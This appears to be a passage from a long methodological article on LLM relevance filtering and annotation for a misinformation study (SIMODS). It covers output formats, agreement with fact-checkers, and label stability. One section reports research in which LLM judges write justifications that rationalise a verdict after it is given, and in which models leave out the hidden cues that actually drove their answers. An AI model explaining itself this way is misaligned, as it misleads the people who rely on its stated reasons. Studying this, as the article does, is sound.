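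The order of label and justification may matter when a label takes several steps to work out and hardly matter when it is obvious, which would reconcile these results. Most posts in a keyword collection are probably obvious, but the wind farm advert and the Cagnes-sur-Mer noise radars are not. Asking for the justification first could help with posts like these, or do harm if its first sentence focuses on the wrong feature.

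SIMODS could have tested whether asking for a justification changed its filter's labels, using the 250 posts on which it developed the prompt. The team could have run the same instructions with a label only, with the label first, and with the justification first, then compared each set of labels with the fact-checkers' labels. With 250 posts, only a fairly large difference would be distinguishable from chance. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes prompts of this kind for model judges. One requires a verdict with an empty explanation field, and another changes only the order, putting the verdict before the explanation.

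### Does JSON make the labels worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that fixed formats such as JSON lower a model's accuracy, and developers have argued about the finding since. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, and can also enforce it with software that blocks any token that would break the format.

The losses Tam and colleagues found were in reasoning tasks. GPT-4o-mini, the SIMODS model, solved 94.6% of a set of school maths problems in free text and 87.0% in OpenAI's JSON mode. On four classification tasks, including choosing one of 49 diagnoses and recognising stereotypes, other models did about as well in JSON mode as in free text, and sometimes better. The team suggests that JSON mode helps by narrowing the possible answers. So even the paper that started the argument gives little reason to worry about JSON in a relevance filter.

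Part of the loss on reasoning tasks came from the order of the fields. In a puzzle about joining the last letters of several names, every GPT-3.5 reply in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered without reasoning first. A team that wants the justification before the label should check the order in the raw replies.

Two replies appeared within months. Kurt wrote *Say What You Mean* for .txt, a company that works on structured output and so has an interest in the result. He pointed out that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the two conditions, and that one of the JSON prompts never mentioned JSON. With matched prompts and the reasoning first, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with an enforced structure on all three reasoning tasks. Dylan Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) reproduced this result for Llama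 and then repeated the tests on GPT-4o-mini. Free text and JSON scored about the same on two tasks. On the third, which involves tracking objects as people swap them, free text scored 95.1% and JSON with an enforced schema 89.8%, and the gap grew to 27 points when the prompt included worked examples. Neither reply tested classification, though both accepted that structure helps there.

Research from 2026 points the same way for labelling but disagrees about what causes the losses elsewhere. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that open-weight models lose accuracy in fixed formats mostly because of the request in the prompt, which lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for enforcement. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost no accuracy when the prompt only requested the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026)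 found the reverse in three open models. Depending on the model, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 25.3 points.

The task in *The Format Tax* most like labelling is a set of multiple-choice science questions. Only 7 of 48 comparisons on that set showed a significant change, against 41 of 48 in maths. But the set had just 198 questions, so the comparisons could easily have missed modest losses.

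*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems. The model solved about 60% when it could reason freely and 51% in JSON mode, a difference small enough to be chance. It solved 34% when the prompt described a long and redundant set of fields, and only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, which in practice left no room for working. The label-first SIMODS format leaves no room for working either. Deciding whether a post matters is far easier than hard maths, so the loss must be much smaller, but it would come from the order of the fields, not from the JSON.

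Descriptions inside the format also act as instructions. When Lin put correct definitions in the system prompt and wrong ones in the schema, GPT-4.1 lost only 3 points, but GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to about 73% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 52.5% to 7%. The SIMODS prompt has a similar but milder conflict between its exceptions for posts without a claim and the wording of its justification field. That conflict could have a larger effect if a team replaces GPT-4o-mini with a newer model.

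### Is the stated reason the real one?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the decision. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. In the label-first format, a model that has labelled a post IRRELEVANT then gives reasons why the post might be irrelevant, and a capable model can find such reasons for almost any post.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied the problem in models that act as judges. Five small open models read pairs of summaries of the same document, said which was better and explained why in two to four sentences. As in SIMODS, the verdict came before the explanation. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, written by one model. The judges could answer "Tie", but they almost always picked a winner and gave reasons for it.

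The team then attached labels saying that one summary came from a language model and the other from older software, and sometimes swapped the labels or used a meaningless badge. Often the verdict stayed the same but the explanation changed. On a scale where 0 means identical explanations and 1 means the greatest possible difference, the average change was 0.75 to 0.81. By the paper's formula, that would make two explanations of the same pair of summaries close to opposites, which is hard to believe, so the figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. A separate measure of how often the wording leaned towards the attached label was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.10 or less for the other three models.

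Making the judge collect its evidence before scoring worked. It wrote notes on each criterion with quoted passages, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without being able to edit them. These judges recognised 82% to 94% of the equal pairs as ties. When the team gave them swapped labels and then revealed the true ones, they changed their verdict 5% to 22% of the time, compared with 76% to 85% for judges that gave their verdict first. Simply telling the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency was much less reliable, and made it easier to sway by padding one summary with redundant text.

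These were small models judging summaries, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. In SIMODS the model never saw the account name or platform, so it had fewer irrelevant cues to follow. But the post itself can contain such cues. A politician's name or an angry tone might make the model more likely to label a post RELEVANT, while its justification cites a claim about the economy.

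Putting the justification first would not guarantee that it is faithful. Tapwal and colleagues build on 2023 work by Miles Turpin and others, who found that models often relied on a hidden cue and left it out of the reasoning they wrote before answering. Quoting is probably the part of the remedy most worth borrowing. A filter could output the exact words of the claim first, then the label, then the reason. Software could check that the quoted words occur in the post, which it cannot do for a paraphrase.

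The team can also test a justification directly on a single post. If the justification for the French deodorant advert cites the claim about pregnancy, the team can delete that claim and run the post again. If the label changes, the claim mattered. If the post stays RELEVANT, something else was enough to produce the label, perhaps the claim of 48-hour protection or the post's resemblance to an example in the prompt.

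### What the justification is still good for

A justification can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model chose the label, because a reader can compare it with the post and the rules. It shows which claim the model attributes to the post. If the justification for the wind farm advert mentions only the hiring, the reader can see that it omits the claim about 50,000 homes and can look for similar posts.

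A justification can also reveal a misreading. If the immigration study had asked for reasons, a justification such as "discusses migration policy" on the post about migrating birds would have shown a reader both the mistake and its cause. A justification can also show that the model took sarcasm literally, or that a TikTok transcript was so garbled that the model described a different video.

Justifications also reveal misapplied rules. If the model discards the Cagnes-sur-Mer post as "very local news", it has applied that rule to the wrong continent. If it discards a post with a clear health claim as promotional, the team has found a real case where its two rules on promotions conflict.

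This requires someone to read the justifications for the discarded posts and check them against the posts, since a fluent justification can also persuade a reader that a wrong label is right. Searching the justifications for words such as "promotional" is a quick way to find candidates. But if 3,000 of them cite promotional intent, changing the promotion rule won't necessarily bring back 3,000 posts, because some would have received the same label with a different justification. To find out how many posts the rule removes, the team would have to change it and run the filter again.

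## How closely do the labels match those of human annotators?

Science Feedback chose the SIMODS prompt by trying several versions on 250 random posts until fact-checkers found the results satisfactory. In the filtering sections of its two reports, it does not state how often the model and the fact-checkers agreed, or how much agreement it considered satisfactory.

### What a test on 250 posts can show

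If the model had matched the fact-checkers on 225 of the 250 posts, or 90%, the 95% interval would run from 85.7% to 93.1%. Over 350,000 posts, the number of mislabelled posts would differ by about 26,000 between the two ends of that interval. Recall would be less certain, because only the relevant posts in the sample count towards it. If the sample had 25 relevant posts and the model kept 22, recall would be 88%, with an interval from 70% to 96%.

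SIMODS covers 24 combinations of platform and language, so an evenly spread sample would include about ten posts from each. Ten posts are weak evidence of a filter's accuracy on any one combination. For example, a filter that was right on only 75% of Polish TikTok transcripts would get at least nine out of ten right in about a quarter of such samples.

The team also chose the prompt using the same posts, which inflates its measured accuracy. If ten prompts were each right 88% of the time, the best would score about 91% on 250 posts by luck alone. This assumes their mistakes are unrelated, but similar prompts tend to fail on the same posts, so the actual inflation would be smaller. Scoring the final prompt on posts that weren't used to choose it would avoid the problem.

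Both reports include an agreement rate, 87.5% for the first wave and 85% for the second, but it compares two fact-checkers with each other, not with the model. It covers only five content categories, such as Credible and Borderline. Irrelevant is not one of them, so the rate doesn't show how consistently fact-checkers judge relevance. The fact-checkers often disagreed over whether a post was Credible or Unverifiable (70 posts in the first wave and 138 in the second), which tends to depend on whether the post states facts or opinions. These disagreements give a hint about relevance, because the first step of the prompt, finding a verifiable claim, makes much the same distinction. In 99 of the 138 posts, the second reader chose Credible and the first chose Unverifiable, so the two seem to have drawn the line in different places.

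For the second wave, Science Feedback relied on the earlier tests. It drew 600 posts per platform and language to end up with 500, which implies that it expected fact-checkers to reject up to one in six, a precision of about 83%. This figure is a planning allowance, not a measurement, and it covers only posts that the model kept. The fact-checkers' Irrelevant marks on the 14,400 sampled posts would give a far better estimate of precision than the 250 test posts.

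Even then, some of those marks would reflect a difference between the fact-checkers' rules and the model's. X has no Slovak language filter, so the team searched with the Czech one and told fact-checkers to mark posts that didn't matter to Slovaks as Irrelevant. The printed prompt doesn't include this rule, so the model could not have followed it.

Science Feedback accounted for disagreement between fact-checkers in its confidence intervals. In the first wave, for example, the first Slovak fact-checker labelled 66 posts Abusive, and 57 of them kept that label in the end. The team recalculated prevalence 1,000 times, each time changing some labels at random to match the rates of disagreement it had observed. The same method would work for the filter's mistakes if the team knew how often the filter made them.

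### Is this post about the topic?

Other teams have published scores for their relevance filters, usually as an F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The invented filter from the 20,000-post example has a precision of 85.7% and a recall of 90%, so its F1 is 0.88. The table below gives the scores for the MAHA and immigration filters and the kappa between the two people who labelled the test posts.

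| Question | Model | Test posts | Kappa between two people | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post about MAHA? (Xue and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 | 400 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Is the tweet about immigration? (*How Growing Toxicity Manifests*) | Gemma 2 | 300 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Is the tweet in a US context? (*How Growing Toxicity Manifests*) | Gemma 2 | 300 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The last two columns can't be compared directly, because kappa subtracts chance agreement and F1 does not. Converting both into rates of disagreement makes them comparable. The rates here assume that half the posts in each test were relevant, which is roughly the share that passed both filters. The two people who read the MAHA posts disagreed on about 4% of them, while GPT-5.1 disagreed with the reference labels on about 7%. For immigration, the people disagreed on about 7% and Gemma 2 on about 8%, a difference too small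 to establish with 300 posts. For the US question, the people disagreed on about 10% and the model on about 19%.

Of the three questions, the US question is the closest to the SIMODS rules on geography, and it was the hardest for both people and the model. A tweet often doesn't indicate its country, and the SIMODS model also received only the text.

A single F1 score also doesn't show whether a filter tends to keep irrelevant posts or lose relevant ones. A filter with an F1 of 0.928 might keep every relevant post with a precision of 87%, or have perfect precision but lose 13% of the relevant posts. For SIMODS, losing relevant posts is the worse mistake. Gemma 2 mostly made the other one, keeping irrelevant tweets.

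The claim that models can label as well as people became prominent in 2023, when Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Both labelled tweets about content moderation (how platforms police what users post), and ChatGPT matched the labels of trained research assistants more often than the crowd workers did.

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) used those tweets to test whether eight newer models could label many tweets in one request. With 100 tweets per request, six of the eight models lost less than two points of accuracy on average across four labelling tasks, and the cost fell by more than 80%. Relevance was the task most sensitive to very large batches. With 1,000 tweets per request, most models lost five to nine points on relevance, and all except the two from OpenAI stayed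 above 83%. Any model that lost at least five points and stayed above 83% must have started above 88%.

The research assistants had a kappa of 0.88 on relevance, which means they disagreed on about 6% of the tweets, given that 59% were relevant. The models were good at this task, though not clearly as good as two trained people. The tweets and their labels are public, so they may be in the training data of newer models, which would make those models look better than they would on unseen posts.

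These results are encouraging, but all of the questions were about whether a post concerns a topic or a country. The impact test in the SIMODS prompt requires more judgement, and GPT-4o-mini is an older and smaller model than GPT-5.1. Most of the test posts were also in English, while SIMODS worked mainly in four other languages. The SIMODS agreement rate is probably not above 90%.

### How the share of relevant posts changes the score

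Three quantities determine how far precision and kappa fall when relevant posts are rare: *p*, the share of posts that are relevant; *r*, the model's recall; and *f*, the share of irrelevant posts that it wrongly keeps. Together they give *k*, the share of all posts that the model keeps:

k = r·p + f·(1 − p)

precision = r·p ÷ k

κ = 2p(1 − p)(r − f) ÷ [p(1 − k) + k(1 − p)]

The invented filter has *r* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.15. The next table applies those rates to collections with different shares of relevant posts.

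| Share of posts relevant | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 98.2% | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 85.7% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 86.3% | 66.7% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 85.5% | 40.0% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 85.1% | 10.9% | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Precision falls because, as relevant posts become rarer, the 15% of irrelevant posts that the model keeps come to outnumber the relevant ones it keeps. Kappa is highest when the two groups are about equal in size and falls as either becomes much larger, because two labellers would then often agree by chance. F1, by contrast, can be high when nearly every post is relevant, even for a filter that removes nothing. In the top row the model's F1 is 0.94, but keeping every post would score 0.95.

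The same thing happens with human labellers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of labellers. On whether a text concerned fiscal policy, pairs of them agreed 88% of the time and alpha was 0.73. On whether a text concerned commercial issues, they agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37. Fewer than 14% of the commercial labels were positive, so a few disagreements lowered alpha sharply.

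In SIMODS, the share of relevant posts probably varied a great deal by platform, because the LinkedIn posts were a random sample instead of keyword matches. If half of the Facebook posts and a tenth of the LinkedIn posts were relevant (both shares are invented), the same filter would have a precision of 86% on Facebook and 40% on LinkedIn. Of 600 LinkedIn posts that the model kept, only about 240 would be usable, short of the planned 500. An agreement rate for the whole project would therefore not describe either platform.

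A good score can also hide many missed posts when a label is rare. When Xue and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort the MAHA posts by campaign priority, its F1 against human labels was 0.85. Two researchers then reviewed 340 posts that the model had assigned to no priority and confirmed 322 of them, or 94.7%. If the 5.3% error rate holds for all 34,000 posts in that group, about 1,800 of them did concern a priority. The model assigned 7,659 posts to a priority, so it may have missed nearly a fifth of the posts that belonged to one.

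### Judging truth is much harder

Tests of GPT-4o-mini on questions of truth and credibility show why the SIMODS team was sensible to keep them out of its filter.

*On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation* (Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada) compares GPT-4o-mini's grades of web pages about health treatments with human grades. The model graded each page from 0 to 2 on how useful it was to someone with a particular question, whether it supported the treatment, and how credible it was. The researchers tried 32 versions of the prompt on repeated samples of 1,000 pages.

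For usefulness, the best prompt reached a kappa of 0.59. For credibility, no prompt got above 0.04, which is almost exactly what chance would produce. Earlier research that the team cites found a median kappa of 0.44 between people judging credibility. The model's credibility grades had almost no connection with which pages people trusted more, even though they were wrong by only a third to half of a grade on average.

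In one case, people gave low credibility to a page that seemed to be a shop selling an ankle brace for tendinitis, while the model gave it high credibility. A filter meant to remove untrustworthy posts, or to keep only those, would make the same mistake with health adverts, on which the SIMODS rules already conflict.

Usefulness is the grade most like relevance, and agreement on it depended on how much information the prompt gave about the user's needs. Kappa was at most 0.24 when the prompt included neither the user's question nor a description of a useful page, and at least 0.37 when it included the question. SIMODS has no individual user with a question, so its definition of "important issues" has to describe what is needed instead.

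Models have done better on misinformation in a narrow field, though the evidence is limited. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) searched TikTok for breast cancer videos and had GPT-5.4-nano judge a screenshot of each one. People also labelled 50 of the videos and found misinformation in 19. The model found 16 of the 19 and wrongly flagged three other videos, for a kappa of 0.75. GPT-5.4-mini flagged nothing wrongly but found only 13 of the 19, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 12. With only 19 positive cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. The interval around GPT-5.4-nano's recall runs from 62% to 94%.

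The model wrongly flagged three of 31 clean videos, or about 10%. At that rate, a collection without any misinformation would still appear to contain about 10%. Jamie and colleagues found misinformation in 6% to 7% of the cancer-related results for clinical searches, so false positives could account for much of that figure, though not for the 54% found for searches about alternative medicine. The model's labels are good enough to show a gap that wide but not to establish the lower figure.

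The results are worse on general misinformation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues compared four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 with a panel of 18 students on posts from X that fact-checkers had already assessed. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 67.2% of the posts, GPT-4o mini on 60.7%, and the panel on 70.1%.

The models' published scores fit a test of 61 posts, 44 of which were misinformation. If that reconstruction is right, answering "misinformation" every time would have scored 72.1%, higher than both the models and the students. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is 0.20 for GPT-4o mini and 0.12 for GPT-4 Turbo, even though GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate. The panel's score slightly overstates how well people do, because the team chose panel members partly by how well they matched the fact-checkers' labels.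 Neither the models nor the students showed much skill here, though the models are old and newer ones would probably do better.

SIMODS had a similar problem with its account labels. GPT-4o-mini found 213 of the 277 accounts that fact-checkers classed as low-credibility, a recall of 77%, but its precision was only 62%. Precision was low partly because two misleading posts were enough to class an account as low-credibility. If the model wrongly flagged just 2% of posts, an account with 100 accurate posts would have a 60% chance of at least two false flags. The fact-checkers also saw the model's suggestions before they decided, so they might have agreed with it less if they had judged the accounts independently.

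### Are people the right standard?

Every score so far uses human labels as the correct answers, but those labels are sometimes wrong. For the question "Can cancer be inherited?", Landrove and colleagues found a page that listed cancer among inherited diseases. The human grader had recorded that the page didn't support the claim. The model labeled the page correctly, but the comparison counted its label as an error.

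Nakamura and colleagues argue more generally against treating human annotators as the standard. Besides labelling the texts themselves, they had 13 language models and 165 crowd workers label texts from the same 14 studies with the same instructions. On the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha fell to 0.28 and the models' scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

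Texts that were hard for the researchers also tended to be hard for the models. In the first group of studies, the models matched one researcher about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

To see whether experts would do better, the team recruited five specialists for two of the studies, on climate security and fiscal policy. For each study, the specialists labelled the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, which is not far above the 50% expected from choosing at random between two answers. The test covers only 20 texts of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

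So some of a model's apparent mistakes come from posts that have no settled answer, which limits how high its score can go. Suppose two fact-checkers make independent mistakes and agree on 94% of posts. Each is then wrong on about 3% of posts, so a perfect model would match either of them on about 97%. If they agree on only 60%, a perfect model would match either of them on about 72%. A filter's agreement rate therefore means little without the rate between two people on the same posts. The SIMODS team could have measured that rate by having two fact-checkers label the 250 test posts separately.

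There are good reasons not to conclude that models can replace people. Nakamura and colleagues worked without training, practice rounds or discussion of difficult cases, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. They also wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, which may have produced wording that suits language models. When they repeated the comparison with detailed instructions from three earlier projects, they got similar results for the stronger models. But how well models compare with people depends on how well the people were prepared. In the MAHA study, two trained researchers with a clear definition disagreed with each other only about half as often as GPT-5.1 disagreed with their labels.

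Crowd workers are an even weaker standard for comparison. Pairs of crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time on the texts where specialists agreed 93% of the time. ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers in 2023, which was a useful result, but that is a low standard for a project that employs professional fact-checkers.

Agreement among models doesn't prove that their labels are accurate either, since they may agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models and 34 crowd workers label posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy, sensationalism, speculation, hate speech and satire. The best combinations of models reached an average alpha of 0.70 with one another, against 0.62 for the best sets of people. But the models' recall against the people's labels ranged from 0.90 for speculation to 0.68 for satire. In the TikTok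 study, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini had a kappa of 0.87 with each other but only 0.73 and 0.64 with people.

Keeping people as the standard also makes practical sense, because the SIMODS filter exists to pass on the posts that fact-checkers would consider relevant, even where a different reading is defensible. When fact-checkers themselves disagree about a post, neither label is clearly wrong, and it is sensible to record the doubt.

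Nakamura and colleagues propose running several models on the collection, having people review the posts on which the models disagree, and reporting a range for the share of relevant posts. For example, if a filter marks 50% of posts relevant, and 10% of all posts are ambiguous and half of those are marked relevant, the true share lies between 45% and 55%. The method assumes that the labels on the unambiguous posts are correct. Specialists matched the models only about 90% of the time even on the texts where the models agreed most, so a team would still need to check a random sample of the posts on which the models are unanimous.

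People may also disagree because the instructions are vague, which a team can fix. In one study, researchers labeled whether US officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was only 0.27. After they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, their alpha rose to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well. The SIMODS rules on promotional posts could probably be improved in the same way. However, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, did worse with the longer instructions. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model, so clearer rules for the fact-checkers would not necessarily improve the filter.

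## How much do the labels change with the wording, the model or the run?

A post's label can change when a team rewords the prompt, redefines what counts as relevant, switches models, or just sends the same request again. Some of these affect the labels much more than others, and they call for different responses.

Rewording and redefining are the easiest to confuse. The SIMODS prompt defines important issues partly as topics likely to affect health or safety. Replacing "topics" with "subjects" would be a paraphrase, and a careful reader would apply both versions in the same way. Removing the preference for the past five years would change the definition, and a careful reader would label some posts differently. A label that changes after a paraphrase is a sign of instability, but a change after a new definition may be what the team wanted. The distinction isn't always sharp, since replacing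 "likely to affect" with "could affect" loosens the rule a little.

### The same request, sent twice

A model chooses each token from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model takes the most probable token every time. If the model gives the wind farm post a 55% probability of RELEVANT, two independent runs at temperature one would disagree on it 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time. For a post at 99%, they would disagree about 2% of the time.

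Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that setting the temperature to zero only hides the model's uncertainty. The wind farm post would get the label RELEVANT on almost every run, but a rewording that moved the probability of that label from 55% to 45% would reverse it. Labels can also differ between runs at temperature zero. Messing cites a 2025 study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

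Messing also compared the effect of repeats with that of other choices by having three models judge whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, using five wordings of the prompt and eight repeats. Repeats accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, because random changes in individual ratings mostly cancel out. Those changes still affected the ratings of individual replies, and the noise was about 30 times as large in the least stable category of reply as in the most stable. A relevance filter would probably behave similarly, so a second run would keep about the same number of posts, but not exactly the same ones. In SIMODS, which samples by views, this difference between runs could decide whether a borderline post with a million views reaches a fact-checker.

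### The same instructions in other words

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) provides the most reassuring evidence on paraphrases. Çelebi and Penczynski used three codebooks that economists had written for human annotators as prompts. One covered whether a chat message contained a promise, and the other two covered how many steps ahead a player in a game was reasoning. They varied the amount of detail in the prompts and, separately, the formatting, framing and wording. Four models answered about 703,000 requests.

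With the codebooks as prompts, the models agreed with the human labels 82% to 88% of the time. Changes of formatting, framing and wording had no significant effect on GPT 5.4's accuracy and only a marginal effect on that of the smaller GPT 5.4-nano. Two open-weight Qwen models were more sensitive, but the same change could help on one task and hurt on another. Çelebi and Penczynski argue that earlier studies found that results varied widely with the wording because they used very short prompts, small models, or both.

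The SIMODS prompt is about as long as this study's full codebook prompts, which ran to 1,000–1,500 words, so its labels should be relatively stable. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the smaller models in the study did not improve significantly with the extra detail and sometimes did worse. The researchers also scored only messages on which two annotators agreed, which removes many of the borderline cases whose labels are most likely to change with rewording. They measured accuracy, which stays the same if a paraphrase corrects 50 labels and makes 50 others wrong.

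*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring agreement between paraphrases of a prompt, just as researchers measure agreement between people, and reports substantial variation on tasks that call for interpretation. The SIMODS impact test calls for much more interpretation than a question like "Is this tweet about immigration?"

Some popular additions to prompts also have unpredictable effects. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks, such as deciding whether a speech mentions environmental impacts. They added either a role ("an expert political scientist") or an instruction to reason step by step, and each sometimes improved the labels and sometimes made them worse. The models ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Still,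 the SIMODS team could not know without a test whether its "expert fact-checker" role helped.

Rewording a prompt can also change the task by accident. In another of Messing's experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions under four versions of a prompt, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth version left out the instruction to reply with a letter, and many replies ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded that version. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%.

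### A different definition

Using a different definition changes far more labels. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a plain-language article by three researchers at the California Institute of Technology, gives the example of a player who tells another "you are awful at this". A gaming company might call that toxic, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. The paper behind the article, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), tests what happens when a model receives the wrong one of two such definitions.

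Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, labelled 1,000 texts from each of five collections of online comments. Each collection had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. The models labelled the texts with no definition, with the right definition, and with six definitions from elsewhere. They also rated their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. The table gives averages for the right definition and four of the wrong ones.

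| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed, compared with no definition | Shift in share marked positive | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 82.0% | 11.3% | reference | 88.1 |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | 82.6% | 17.5% | −7.2 points | 90.6 |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 points | 88.1 |
| Toxicity (GameTox, a gaming dataset) | 79.6% | 15.4% | +0.5 points | 86.5 |
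| Gaming toxicity, broadly defined | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 points | 88.5 |

The models followed the wrong definitions, marking fewer texts under narrow ones and more under broad ones. Their confidence barely changed, and it was highest under one of the narrowest definitions. Casanova and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects how sure the model is given its instructions, and can't reveal that the instructions are wrong. The SIMODS prompt seems to draw the geographic boundary in a different place from the project's reports. If it does, asking GPT-4o-mini for a confidence score would not have exposed the mismatch.

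The GameTox row also shows that the share of positive labels is a poor test of stability. That share was within half a percentage point of the reference, although 15.4% of individual labels differed from those the models gave without a definition.

The right definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%, but it changed 11.3% of labels. With two possible labels, every change either fixes an error or creates one, so it must have corrected about 6.5% of the labels and made about 4.8% wrong. Overall, better instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made without them, and 35.7% for GPT-4o-mini. For errors made with more than 90% confidence, the rate was 20.8%. A team that keeps revising its prompt should therefore expect many of the model's mistakes to remain.

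Casanova and colleagues suggest a quick check before labelling starts. They asked each model for its own explanation of what makes content toxic, then measured how close the answer was to the dataset's definition. Models whose answers were closer tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). SIMODS could ask a candidate model what makes a post relevant to public debate. If the answer covered elections and wars but not health claims in adverts, the team would know to test posts with those claims first.

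These results are all about toxicity, and models' training data contains a great deal of argument about that topic. Training may bias their relevance labels less, which would make those labels easier to steer. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average accuracy of the nine models across all conditions, though none of the others is recent.

### A different model

In Messing's safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular replies. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the variance came mostly from the few borderline cases.

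The effect of wording depended on the model. The interaction between the two accounted for 12.4% of the variance, so a rewording could shift one model's ratings without shifting another's in the same way. A prompt that SIMODS tuned on GPT-4o-mini would therefore need to be tuned again, or at least retested, on any replacement model.

A larger or better-known model won't necessarily label posts better. In the tests by McLaren and colleagues, a different model came first on each of the four tasks. GPT OSS, the smallest of the six by parameter count, tied for the best average, ahead of models more than three times its size. Within the DeepSeek R1 family, the version with 8 billion parameters did best, ahead of the larger ones. These are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, but whichever models a team is considering, it should compare them on its own posts, using labels from its own fact-checkers.

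Casanova and colleagues found that the choice of definition mattered more than the choice of model. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition, while the choice of model made a difference of about 5 points on average. This doesn't contradict Messing's result, which is about paraphrases, because his prompts all had to ask for the same thing in the same format. Together, the two results suggest that a team should spend its effort on what the prompt asks for and which model answers it, and much less on phrasing.

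### When changed labels change the finding

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied the conclusions that researchers would draw from language models' labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 models do them with a range of prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels.

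The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology, and it approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold of statistical significance. A hundred human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10%, which was lower than the rate with 100,000 model labels.

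Prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in this risk. Yet by picking from the models and paraphrases in the study, a dishonest researcher could have produced a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. A typical rewording changes little, but someone who tries many combinations and reports only one has many chances to get the result they want.

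The 31% figure doesn't apply to SIMODS, where people decide which posts are false and the model only decides which posts they see. Baumann and colleagues still give a reason to trust large differences more than small ones. No plausible rewording of the filter would erase the gap between TikTok, at about 20% mis/disinformation in the first wave, and LinkedIn, at about 2%, but rewording might erase a difference of two or three points between platforms.

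Labelling more posts doesn't solve the problem. In simplified form, Messing's formula for the uncertainty of an average is:

variance = (variance between posts ÷ N) + (variance between wordings ÷ V) + (variance between models ÷ M)

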